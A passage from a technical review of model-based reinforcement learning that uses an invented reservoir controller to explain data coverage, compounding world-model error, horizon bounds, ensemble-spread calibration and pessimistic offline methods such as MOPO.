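These ratios imply a much shorter horizon. The transformer's error is 0.000229 at 25 steps on Push-T and about 0.0024, roughly ten times as large, at only 5 steps on Stack-T. With a tolerance of 0.000229, the model would have a horizon of 25 steps on Push-T and less than 5 on Stack-T, even though each variable passed the coverage checks on its own.

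*AnyGoal* reports that contact-rich variants often raised the prediction error by one to three orders of magnitude, even when the models received the true state, while free-movement variants raised it far less. Cube-Hop is an exception, because the errors of two of the three true-state models rose by factors of 14 to 181 even though the robot doesn't move the cube. Any increase may also come partly from movements that are harder to predict than those in the base task.

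A model's error on a variant can be low relative to its base error simply because the base error is large. On Cube-Diagonal at 5 steps, the third true-state model's error was only 0.58 times its base error, but that base error was 0.052, more than 900 times the transformer's 0.000056. The two models had similar errors on the variant, about 0.030 for the third true-state model and 0.053 for the transformer. Engineers who compare errors inside and outside the record should therefore report the absolute figures as well as the ratios.

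Planning success also depends on how exact the plan must be. With the transformer, planning succeeded far more often on Cube-Hop than on Cube, even though the model's errors were larger on Cube-Hop. A planner can reach a goal in open space with an inaccurate model because many paths lead there, but few paths work when the robot must touch an object in the right way.

Results on TwoRoom show that better prediction doesn't guarantee better planning. In the TR-Route variant, the agent follows a triangular route, and the images look like those in the training data. At 25 steps, all five image-based models had lower prediction errors than on the base task, at 0.01 to 0.94 times the base-task values. Planning success still fell for three of them, from 89% to 81%, 90% to 73% and 76% to 62%. The other two image-based models and all three true-state models stayed at or near 100%. *AnyGoal* suggests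 that a model's internal representation may distort the distances the planner uses to measure closeness to the goal.

Image-based models can also fail because an image is new to them. On Avoid-T, one such model's planning success dropped from 85% to 27%, while all three true-state models reached at least 99%.

### Signals that a prediction is unreliable

Coverage checks compare a policy with the data. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested whether signals from the model itself can also show where it will fail. They built MMBench2, a dataset with 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, and trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks. They describe three types of failure, which they call hallucinations because the predicted video still looks plausible:

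- In perceptual hallucination, the model misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. It may show an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data.
- In action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction barely depends on the action. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions among examples, and they count the action as ignored if the error rises by less than 10%.
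- In scene-diverging hallucination, a longer prediction leads to impossible events, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang then tested three signals that can be computed without knowing the true outcome. The first measures how much a predicted state changes when it is turned into an image and back. The second measures how much the prediction changes during the last steps of generating it. The third measures how much predictions vary between random seeds. All three also rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the amount of motion.

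Across about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the predicted video. The next table compares the signals with simpler measures by their AUC for detecting each kind of failure.

| Measure | Ignored action | Diverging scene |
|---|---|---|
| Image round trip | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Movement during generation | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variation between seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
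| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames per task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The amount of motion alone did nearly as well as the signals for diverging scenes, so the signals are mainly useful for finding ignored actions. The number of frames per task did barely better than chance, and a large dataset can still lack the combinations that matter.

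This test used sequences from tasks that the model had trained on, so it is weak evidence about a policy that moves far from the record. Hansen and Wang note that they haven't tested larger models or real robots. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) measure coverage from the training data instead of relying on the model's uncertainty, warning that generative models can be confident far from their data.

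Another of their experiments shows that coverage depends on whose actions the model must predict. They gave copies of the model 50 extra episodes from each of 20 tasks, ten of them new to it. The copies differed only in who produced those episodes. On the new tasks, the researchers measured how many decibels (dB) better each copy's predicted video was than a video that repeats the last frame. When the test used expert behaviour, the copy given expert data scored 2.64 dB and the copy given human play scored 2.20 dB. When the test used human play, the first copy scored 3.04 dB and the second 5.58 dB.

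### Checking the controller against the log

The reservoir engineers can start with a check that needs no simulation. They give the controller the readings from each of 10,000 recorded mornings and note the release it chooses. The table compares these choices with the operators', again with invented numbers. In each cell, the first figure is the share of all mornings that fall there under the operators' choices, and the second is the share under the controller's.

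| | Small release | Medium release | Large release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low level | 28% / 14% | 2% / 6% | 0% / 10% |
| Middle level | 12% / 8% | 27% / 20% | 1% / 12% |
| High level | 1% / 2% | 9% / 10% | 20% / 18% |

Checking one variable at a time reveals nothing unusual, because each level and each size of release accounts for at least 21% of the log. The engineers therefore have to check combinations of level and release size. If they count a cell as covered when it holds more than 1% of the log, the uncovered cells contain 10% + 12% + 2% = 24% of the controller's choices, but only 2% of the operators' choices.

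For later days, the engineers have to simulate the controller. They start the model from many recorded mornings, let the controller choose a release, predict the next level, and repeat this for six days. A plan should count as outside the record from the first day the record doesn't cover, even if it later seems to return, because the states after that day depend on a prediction that no recorded case supports. If 24% of the remaining plans leave the record each day, 76% are still inside after one day, 44% after three and 19% after six. The record would then directly support the six-day horizon for only that 19% of plans.

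The simulation has a weakness, because it uses the model that the engineers are trying to check. Model B would predict that a level 1.0 m above target falls to 0.26 m in six days even if the gates stay shut, when it would really stay at 1.0 m. A simulation with model B would therefore keep showing familiar levels and make coverage look better than it is. The engineers can look for such places in several ways:

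- They can calculate the action-sensitivity score in every cell that the controller uses. If it is near zero where a release should lower the level, they shouldn't trust the simulation there.
- They can run the same plans through a separate calculation, such as a water balance based on the reservoir's measured shape, and mark the days on which the two disagree.
- They can repeat the comparison with other variables included, such as rainfall and season, because a cell that looks full may contain large releases from wet winters only.

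Any places that remain doubtful need a closed-loop test, in which the controller acts on the real system or a trusted simulator.

The engineers should report the threshold along with the share outside the record. Kim and colleagues use a different rule, which counts how many recorded cases are missing for an action in a given situation:

missing cases = n × max(0, 1/(k × M) − recorded share of the action)

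Here n is the number of recorded cases, k is the number of possible actions and M limits how heavily training may weight a rare case. If we apply the rule to each level separately, with three release sizes and an M of 20, each size must make up at least 1/60 of the mornings at that level. The 3,000 low-level mornings would therefore need 50 large releases, and the log has none. The 100 large releases on the 4,000 middle-level mornings are enough, although the 1% rule counted that cell as uncovered. The small releases at high levels also pass. Under this rule, 10% of the controller's choices are outside the record, compared with 24% under the 1% rule.

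Kim and colleagues point out that giving rare cases more weight in training can help when the record has a few examples of a combination, but not when it has none. If the controller needs to make large releases at low levels, someone has to try them and record the results. If it doesn't, the engineers can forbid them.

### When a model needs only local coverage

Covering every combination of values soon becomes impossible as variables are added. Dividing level, inflow, release, rainfall and soil wetness into ten ranges each gives 100,000 cells, and a log of 10,000 days leaves at least 90% of them empty. *AnyGoal* argues that a model doesn't require data from every cell if each part of the system depends on only a few variables.

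Suppose that tomorrow's inflow depends only on rainfall and soil wetness, and that tomorrow's level depends only on today's level, inflow and release. The engineers then need to cover 100 cells for the inflow and 1,000 for the level. A large release in an unusually dry autumn might be new as a whole, but each of the two mechanisms would receive inputs it had already met. *AnyGoal* proves that in such a case the error of a one-step prediction is at most

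√(ε₁² + ε₂² + …)

where each ε is the largest error of one mechanism on the inputs that the record covers. The result holds for any new combination of those inputs.

This doesn't help with a large release at a low level, because the level's mechanism takes both as inputs. For that, the engineers would need to know more about the physics. If they know that tomorrow's volume is today's volume plus inflow minus release, they can infer that a given release changes the volume by the same amount at any level, and they no longer need examples of that combination. *AnyGoal* gives a similar reason why its free-movement variants were easier. In open space, an action usually moves the agent in the same way wherever it is, while the effect of a push depends on how the agent touches the block.

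The proof has demanding conditions. The state must include everything that matters for the next step, and the model must have learned the right mechanisms. A good fit to the record doesn't show that the model has learned them, since model B also fits perfectly. The mechanisms can also change between regimes, such as free movement and contact, or a reservoir below its spillway and one flowing over it. Each regime needs its own coverage, and the model has to identify which regime applies. *AnyGoal* presents the result as one set of sufficient conditions and doesn't claim that models can learn such mechanisms from expert behaviour alone.

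The bound also covers only a single step. In a six-day forecast, each day's error changes the next day's inputs, and the predicted level may drift out of the recorded range. Even if all the conditions hold on the first day, the engineers still have to check how long each mechanism's inputs stay within the recorded range.

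## Calculating how the horizon shrinks as the policy departs from the record

The coverage check measures how often the controller leaves the record, but not how many days of a forecast the engineers can still rely on. For a safety claim, they need probabilities, such as the chance that the water passes the flood mark within ten days, so they set the tolerance as a probability instead of a height. For any event, the model's probability must be within 0.01 of the true one. The horizon is the largest number of days for which they can guarantee this.

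### Adding up the one-step errors

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If tomorrow's level will be low, middle or high with true probabilities of 20%, 65% and 15%, and the model predicts 20%, 70% and 10%, the differences are 0, 5 and 5 percentage points, so the distance is 0.05.

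To get from one day to H days, imagine replacing the real reservoir with the model one day at a time, while the controller chooses every release:

- In one version, the real reservoir produces all H days. In the next, it produces all but the last day, and the model produces that one. This continues until the model produces every day.
- Two neighbouring versions differ only in who or what produces a single day, day t. Before day t, both follow the real reservoir under the controller, so they reach the same states and actions with the same probabilities.
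- On day t, the two versions move apart by the model's one-step error in those states and actions.
- After day t, both versions follow the model. Putting two distributions through the same model and the same policy can't move them further apart.

Neighbouring versions therefore differ by at most the average one-step error on day t. Going from all real to all model takes H replacements, so

|P(event within H days) − P̂(event within H days)| ≤ E₁ + E₂ + … + E_H

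Here P is the true probability, P̂ is the model's, and E_t is the total variation distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions, averaged over the states and actions the deployed policy visits on day t. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) uses the same technique of switching models partway through a trajectory. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) reach a similar sum by adding up the distance between the two state distributions step by step.

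If the average one-step error is 0.001 every day, ten days use up the allowance of 0.01, so the horizon is ten days.

As *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) points out, the average in such a bound is over the states a policy visits in the real environment, not in the model. If the engineers made the replacements in the opposite order, the average would be over the states the controller visits in the model. They can generate those states on a computer, but they still don't know how the real reservoir would respond in them.

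### Density ratios

If the engineers find an average one-step error of 0.001 on held-out days, that error applies to the operators' states and actions, not the controller's. Even this figure is an estimate, because each recorded day shows only one outcome, and engineers sometimes use the disagreement within an ensemble as a stand-in. Janner and colleagues give a version of their bound that uses the error under the new policy, but warn that it is hard to apply because supervised learning usually controls the error only on data from the previous policy.

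Suppose that, in any state, the controller is at most r times as likely as the operators to choose any given release. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of each choice and of each response by the reservoir. The reservoir responds with the same probabilities whoever operates the gates, so these factors cancel when we divide the controller's probability by the operators'. One factor of at most r remains for each choice. The result is the density ratio, which shows how many times more likely a history is under the controller than under the operators. After t choices it can reach rᵗ, so

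E_t under the controller ≤ rᵗ × E_t under the operators

With r = 1.5 and a held-out error of 0.001, the terms for the first four days are 0.0015, 0.00225, 0.003375 and 0.00506. The first three add up to about 0.0071 and all four to about 0.0122. Only three days fit within the allowance, compared with ten when the policies agree.

| Largest ratio r | Horizon with held-out error 0.001 | Horizon with held-out error 0.0001 |
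|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 100 days |
| 1.1 | 6 days | 24 days |
| 1.5 | 3 days | 8 days |
| 2 | 2 days | 5 days |
| 3 | 1 day | 3 days |
| 12 | 0 days | 1 day |

Reducing the model's error to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long if the controller's policy matches the operators', but adds only five days at r = 1.5. The engineers may therefore gain more by keeping the controller's policy closer to the operators' than by improving the model's held-out score.

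In the invented comparison of 10,000 mornings, the controller makes large releases at low levels on 10% of mornings, which the operators never did. The ratio is infinite on those mornings, so the bound gives no limit. If the model is completely wrong on them, they alone add 0.1 to the first day's error. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) calls a finite ratio a necessary condition for every method that reweights recorded data to evaluate a new policy. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, use a single coverage constant, the largest ratio of any policy of interest's visits to those in the data. They write that "the guarantee is void" if the data don't cover the states an adversary will visit.

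The engineers could forbid large releases at low levels, or have the controller stop planning at the edge of the covered region. The largest remaining ratio would still be 12, because the controller makes large releases at middle levels on 12% of mornings and the operators did so on 1%. In the worst case, where the model makes all its errors in that cell, the horizon is then zero days. An error of 0.1 on 1% of mornings gives the held-out average of 0.001, and the same error on 12% of mornings gives 0.012. If the model is equally accurate in every cell, the controller's average on the first day stays at 0.001. The engineers can narrow this range by measuring the error separately in each cell, although the middle-level cell has only 100 mornings of data.

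The factor rᵗ can also overstate the difference between the policies, because old actions may stop affecting the system's state. Suppose the operators make a large release on 40% of days and the controller on 60%, whatever the level, and each day's state depends only on the previous day's release. The ratio for any day's state and action is then at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, however many days have passed. With a held-out error of 0.0001, the horizon is 44 days instead of eight.

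*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) uses this idea to estimate a policy's average reward from recorded data. It replaces the product of ratios over time with one ratio of average visits to each state and action. That ratio is hard to estimate because it depends on the system's unknown transition probabilities. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that, without further assumptions, the amount of data needed to evaluate a policy in a large state space must in general grow exponentially with the horizon.

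### Why a bound can exceed the largest possible error

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, usually judges a policy by its discounted return. This is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. If γ is 0.99 and no reward exceeds r_max, the return is at most r_max/(1 − γ), or 100 r_max. Janner and colleagues prove that

true return ≥ predicted return − [ 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π/(1 − γ) ]

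In this formula, ε_m limits the average one-step error on the behaviour policy's states, and ε_π is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' choices in any state. If both are 0.01, the first term is 594 r_max and the second is 4 r_max, so the formula allows the true return to fall short of the prediction by 598 r_max. If rewards are never negative, the shortfall can't exceed 100 r_max anyway. For the formula to give a tighter limit than that, equal values of ε_m and ε_π would have to be below about 0.0017.

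For a perfect model (ε_m = 0) with ε_π = 0.01, the formula still allows a shortfall of 400 r_max, even though such a model predicts every policy's return correctly. This happens because the proof compares the old policy's true return first with the new policy's true return and then with the new policy's predicted return. Each comparison adds a penalty for the difference between the policies, although these differences would cancel.

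The bound is also loose because the proof adds the same error at every step without limit. After 200 steps with an error of 0.01, the sum is 2, although no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) avoids this by tracking how much probability the real and modelled systems still share. If the one-step distance is at most ε in every state, they share at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. For ε = 0.01, that is at least about 37% after 100 steps and 13% after 200.

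With γ = 0.99, a one-step distance of 0.01 and correct rewards between 0 and 1, the older simulation lemma bounds the error in the predicted return at 99. Lobel and Parr lower this bound to 49.7. They construct two systems whose returns differ by exactly this amount, which shows that no smaller bound can hold under their assumptions. In one system, an agent stays in a rewarding state forever, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward.

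Lobel and Parr's result makes little difference over short horizons. With an error of 0.001 a day for ten days, it gives a total error of 0.00996 instead of 0.01. It also assumes that the limit on the one-step error holds in every state and for every policy, which a held-out average doesn't establish. The result therefore tightens the calculation of how errors accumulate, but it doesn't solve the problem that the controller departs from the record.

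A limit of 598 on a quantity that can't exceed 100 rules out no possible outcome, so the engineers can't infer from it that the controller will do badly. They also can't assume that the real error is small just because the bound is loose. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives a chain of states in which a model's small chance of a false failure at each step produces almost the largest error its bound permits. With a chance of 0.001 per step over ten steps, the bound is 0.045 times the reward for a single step, and the actual error is 0.0449 times that reward.

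*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) contrasts learned models' bad reputation in practice with the theory, in which their errors accumulate no worse than those of methods that don't use a model. Experimental results are mixed too. Janner and colleagues found that on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the trained policy's returns in the model were highly correlated with its returns in the real environment. But their method keeps collecting data with the current policy and retraining the model, so the record is updated as the policy changes.

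In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) kept the model fixed and trained ten existing policies further inside it on each of two simulated walking and running tasks. The policies' real returns fell by an average of 22.4 on one task, where they had originally scored between 40 and 116, and by 28.5 on the other, where they had scored between 24 and 171. The reservoir engineers are in a similar position if they train the controller on the operators' log and never update it.

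### Starting short forecasts from real states

Using the model for only a few steps at a time limits accumulated error. Janner and colleagues start each simulated trajectory from a state in the real data and let the current policy act in the model for k steps, which they call a branched rollout. The agent can train on many short rollouts from different points in a long task, so it doesn't need a model that is accurate from beginning to end.

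The first bound for branched rollouts doesn't support using the model at all. With the same values as before, the error bound is 204 r_max for k = 0, which means no model steps, and 208 r_max for k = 1. The bound rises because it assumes that the model's error grows by the full amount of the policy change.

To check this assumption, they trained a model on one policy's data and measured its error on later policies without retraining it. The error rose as the policies moved away from the data, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data. They therefore derived another bound that uses ε_m′, the model's error under the new policy:

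true return ≥ branched return − 2r_max [ γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m′/(1 − γ) ]

If ε_π is 0.01 and ε_m′ is 0.005, the best rollout length is 69 steps, but the bound is still about 169 r_max, which is too large to rule anything out. If ε_m′ is 0.001, the best length is 230 steps and the bound falls to about 66 r_max, which is small enough to rule out some outcomes. However, ε_m′ can't be found from a passive record, because measuring it requires observing the new policy acting in the real system.

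These calculated lengths are much longer than those that worked best in the experiments. On Hopper, the best schedule started with one step and rose to 15 during training. Keeping the length at one step retained much of the benefit, while rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies even though the model was accurate enough to produce them. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the common choice of fewer than ten steps to errors in the return growing with the square of the horizon.

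The reservoir controller already restarts its forecast each morning from a measured water level, so yesterday's prediction error doesn't carry over. But even a correct measurement doesn't supply the examples missing from the log. A short forecast also leaves out late consequences, such as a water shortage two months after a large release.

### Staying near the behaviour policy

The engineers can instead limit how far the controller departs from the operators. If they keep r at 1.1, the table gives a horizon of six days. The controller could then raise the probability of a release from 50% to 55%, but it couldn't take any action the operators never took.

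They could also limit how often the controller makes a different choice. Suppose it differs from the operators with probability at most 0.001 each day. By day t it has departed with probability at most 0.001 × t, and the model's error after a departure is at most 1. The average error on day t is therefore at most 0.001 + 0.001 × t, which is 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005 for the first four days. The first three add up to 0.009, so three days fit within the allowance of 0.01. This calculation works even if the new action is missing from the record, because the controller takes it so rarely. It doesn't help with the invented controller, which chooses a different size of release on at least 27% of mornings.

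*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) relies on this kind of closeness. It limits the model's error along a new policy's predicted trajectories, provided that they closely match the expert's. This condition also limits how much the policy can improve on the expert, and the engineers presumably want a controller because they expect it to do something better than the operators did.

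Collecting more varied data lets the controller depart further from the record. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* requires the policy that collects the data to give every action a minimum probability. If the operators had chosen among three release sizes at random on 10% of mornings, each size would have had a probability of at least 1/30, and the ratio would be at most 30 instead of being infinite. A held-out error of 0.001 could still become 0.03 on the first day. To guarantee even one day, the engineers would need a held-out error of about 0.0003.

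Dann and colleagues propose a more targeted way to collect data. They define a task in which an agent in the real system earns the model's one-step error as its reward, so the best policy leads the agent to places where the model is wrong. They prove that the largest error in any policy's predicted return is at most a constant times the most this agent could earn. In continuous control tasks, they report reducing prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. At a real dam, an agent that looks for the model's worst errors could cause a flood, so the engineers would need a trusted simulator or strict limits on the agent's actions.

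### Weighting errors by their effect on decisions

Total variation distance does not depend on how large a prediction error is. If the level is certain to be 35.00 m and the model predicts 35.01 m with certainty, the distance is 1, its maximum, although a 1 cm error hardly matters to anyone at the dam.

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) measures the error as a distance between states instead, which for the reservoir means metres. If the model's one-step error is at most ε and the real system multiplies a difference between two states by at most L per step, then for a fixed sequence of actions

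error after k steps ≤ ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

Suppose ε is 0.05 m and the tolerance is 0.30 m. If L is 0.8, the error never exceeds 0.25 m and the horizon is unlimited. If L is 0.95, the limit on the error rises to about 0.26 m on day six and 0.302 m on day seven, so the horizon is six days. In the earlier example, the system kept 80% of a deviation because the physics kept 95% and the operators removed another 15%. Engineers who took L from the record would use 0.8 and conclude that the horizon is unlimited, but the correct value for a fixed release plan is 0.95. The one-step error limit, ε, also has to hold for every state and action that occurs under the plan.

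The other approach is to ask how much each error changes the predicted value of a policy. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) states a version of the simulation lemma that does this:

value gap ≤ sum over steps of the average of | E_real[V̂(next state)] − E_model[V̂(next state)] |

V̂ is the value the model assigns to a state for the remaining steps, and the average is over states and actions that the policy visits in the real system. In the example with low, middle and high levels, the total variation distance was 0.05. Suppose that V̂ is the predicted chance of a later flood, which is 1% from a middle level and 3% from a high one. The model wrongly moves five percentage points of probability from high to middle, so the error in the chance of a flood is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. If the chance from a high level were 90%, the error would be about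 0.045. With this weighting, the model's errors increase the bound only to the extent that they change the predicted flood risk.

Dann and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an environment containing a television that shows static. A model that ignores the static predicts the images badly but can still give the correct value for every policy. But the weighting doesn't remove the need for coverage, because the average is still over the deployed policy's visits.

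Ariq and Ahmad show that a model's error in comparing two policies depends only on the difference between its errors in predicting their returns. If the model underestimates both returns by the same amount, it still ranks the policies correctly. They trained 45 policies on each of two tasks and compared the model's ranking with the real one. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.962 on one task and 0.800 on the other.

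They were much less successful at proving that a chosen policy was the best. After 64 real test episodes, their method certified its choice in 13.2% of cases on one task and in none on the other. On the second task, picking the policy with the highest predicted return also led to larger losses when there were more candidates, with the average loss compared with the best available policy rising from 0.047 with eight candidates to 0.083 with 32, on a normalised scale.

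A correct ranking may be enough to choose between release plans, but it doesn't show that the chosen plan is safe. A model that underestimates the water level by 0.2 m under every plan still ranks the plans correctly, but it can wrongly predict that the water will stay below the flood mark.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if policies may change from step to step, any model that distinguishes between policies and doesn't reproduce their true ranking exactly must put at least one pair in the wrong order. The paper then uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a "safe horizon" within which a relaxed version of this failure can't occur. To calculate such a horizon for the reservoir, the engineers would need a limit on the model's error in every state, including the low levels at which nobody has made a large release.

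## Reading ensemble spread when the agent chooses the states

To calculate the controller's horizon, the engineers need the model's error on the controller's states and actions, but they can't get it from the operators' log. Ensemble spread looks like a substitute because they can calculate it without observed outcomes. They can train several models, called the members of the ensemble, on the same log and compare the members' predictions for any release plan, including one that nobody has tried.

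### Why spread can track error on a passive record

Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way to make ensemble members differ, which is to train each one from different random initial parameters and on a different random sample of the record. The members learn nearly the same relationship where the record has many similar cases. Their predictions differ more where it has few, which is also where errors are likely.

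This covers only part of the error. Each member's prediction can be written as

prediction = true outcome + shared error + own error

The spread is the typical distance between each member's prediction and the members' average. The true outcome and the shared error are the same for every member, so subtracting the average removes them. The spread therefore measures only the errors that differ between members, and it is a good guide to the total error only while the shared error is small.

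The engineers can check this by comparing spread with the error of the ensemble's average on held-out days. Suppose they sort the invented reservoir's three-day forecasts by spread into three equal groups, and the typical errors are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.14 m. If the spreads are about the same as these errors, their order and size are both right. If the spreads are 0.010, 0.016 and 0.028 m, their order is still right but they are five times too small. With normally distributed errors, 68% of outcomes should lie within one spread of the forecast, but only 16% would lie within these smaller spreads.

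Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found a gap of this kind in RWM-U, a published five-member ensemble world model of a four-legged robot. On recorded movements, the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.90 at 100 steps, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But only 4.6% of errors were no larger than the spread. If the errors were normally distributed, the spread would be about 17 times too small.

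One cause is that the software gives every member the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, so the members' differences can't build up from step to step. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share within one spread rose to 33%. Rescaling the spread separately for each horizon brought that share to the expected 68%, but the share within two spreads stayed below the expected 95%, so large errors were still more common than the spread implied. The data came from ten 20-second recordings of one robot, and no policy acted on the predictions.

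Even a passive check can miss a problem if it covers only large-scale averages. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared AI weather ensembles with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For wind patterns about 4,000 km across or larger, the spread of three AI ensembles caught up with the Centre's after about 12 hours. At about 400 km, one of the three, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with less than a tenth of the Centre's wind variance and didn't show the rapid growth the researchers expected.

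### Errors that all members share

The confounded release record gives every member the same wrong answer. All of them learn a 40.1% risk of a rise after a release instead of the true 16.4%, an error of about 24 percentage points. If each member estimates the risk from its own random sample of the log, the spread depends on the number of recorded releases:

| Days in the log | Recorded releases | Spread (percentage points) | Error for a set release (percentage points) |
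|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 340 | 2.7 | about 24 |
| 10,000 | 3,400 | 0.84 | about 24 |
| 100,000 | 34,000 | 0.27 | about 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 340,000 | 0.08 | about 24 |

More data shrinks the spread towards zero but doesn't reduce the error. With 10,000 days, the error is already 28 times the spread. Checking against held-out days can't reveal this, because those days are confounded too.

Shared error can also come from the type of model. Benechehab and colleagues distinguish between estimation error, which comes from too little data, and approximation error, which arises when the chosen type of model can't represent the true system. If every member predicts that the level always falls in proportion to the size of the release, they will all be wrong in the same direction once water flows over the spillway.

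Members may also agree outside the record because they have learned the same shortcut. Suppose all five members are copies of model B, which ignores the release. For the earlier release of 0.6 m, the spread is zero and the error is 0.40 m. If two of the five had learned to subtract the release, the spread would be about 0.20 m and the engineers would have a warning. Both models fit the log perfectly, so nothing in it makes such a mix likely.

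A common ensemble design makes agreement even more likely. The five members of RWM-U share one trunk, the part of the network that summarises the history, and differ only in the parts that turn this summary into a prediction. Singh points out that the members can disagree only about what the trunk carries. If a reservoir model's trunk had dropped the size of the release, no member could use that information.

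Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's models tracks their prediction error when actions are set by intervention. The experiment ran each action sequence from the same starting states in both a simulator and the world models. For one family of five models, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the states and actions resembled those of a policy trained for the task. With random actions it was 0.027, so disagreement gave almost no warning of error. In two other model families, tested over a range of familiar and unfamiliar conditions, the correlations were 0.776 and 0.417.

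These results conflict with a claim in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) that prediction error outside the data is typically highly correlated with this kind of uncertainty. *Beyond Conservatism* reports a pattern closer to Vakalis's first result. Error generally rose with disagreement where expert data supported the model, but elsewhere the relation was weaker and error did not always rise. The correlation evidently depends on the model and on how far the actions depart from the data, so engineers can't rely on a correlation measured on another system.

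Adding a measure of distance from the training data doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Vakalis's first family, an equal mix of disagreement and distance ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone. In the other two families, the same mix lowered the correlation from 0.776 to 0.756 and from 0.417 to 0.388.

### How an optimiser selects favourable errors

Even a well-calibrated spread can understate the error in the plan a controller chooses. Suppose the controller compares 100 release plans that would all lead to the same peak water level. The model's errors in predicting the peaks are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the spread matches this for every plan. The controller chooses the plan with the lowest predicted peak, which is the one the model underestimates most. On average, the largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations, so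 the water will peak about 0.25 m higher than predicted.

The model underestimates a randomly picked plan by more than 0.30 m about once in 740 cases, but it does so about once in eight for the plan the controller picks. If the controller searches 10,000 plans, the average underestimate for the plan it picks rises to about 0.39 m, which exceeds the tolerance, although the model and its spread are unchanged.

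The effect is smaller when some plans really are better. If the true peaks also vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, a low prediction partly reflects a lower true peak, and the average underestimate for the plan chosen from 100 falls to about 0.18 m. Similar plans also tend to have similar errors, which leaves the optimiser fewer independent errors to choose from.

An error that is the same for every plan doesn't affect which plan is chosen. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) separates this common part from the rest. For a model trained on the block-pushing task Push-T, total prediction error fell by 82% between the first and tenth rounds of training, mainly because the common part shrank. The model's ranking of candidate actions didn't keep pace, and its rank correlation fell from 0.312 after the ninth round to 0.188 after the tenth. Engineers can't conclude from a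 fall in total error that the optimiser has fewer favourable errors to find.

Earlier work found the same problem when the optimiser can also choose which ensemble member's predictions to use. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues, 2020) showed that an algorithm that plans with optimistic predictions can keep selecting the least accurate models in an ensemble.

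The reservoir engineers can reduce the bias by scoring the chosen plan with a second ensemble trained on separate years. The second ensemble's errors didn't affect the choice, so they are as likely to be unfavourable as favourable. Errors that both ensembles share will still bias the score. And if the controller keeps proposing plans until one scores well on the second ensemble, it is selecting on that ensemble's errors too.

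### Pessimistic planning with MOPO and MOReL

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record without new trials. Two methods from 2020 try to stop the policy from exploiting the model's errors by making the model pessimistic where it is uncertain. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward at every step:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × u(state, action)

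Here u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets its weight. Suppose λ is 1 and the controller compares two release plans by their benefit in points. Plan X has a predicted benefit of 10 and a true benefit of 7. Plan Y has a predicted benefit of 8 and a true benefit of 7.8. If u is 3 for X and 0.5 for Y, the penalised scores are 7 and 7.5, so the controller correctly chooses Y. Each plan's true benefit is at least as high as its penalised score.

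MOPO proves that this holds in general. A policy's real return is at least its return in the penalised model, provided that u is at least as large as the true distance between the model's prediction and the real outcome distribution for every state and action. The penalty is summed over the states that the policy visits in the model, so the engineers could calculate this lower limit on the real return without letting the controller operate the dam. But they could do so only because u limits how wrong the model is in those states, which is information the log does not contain.

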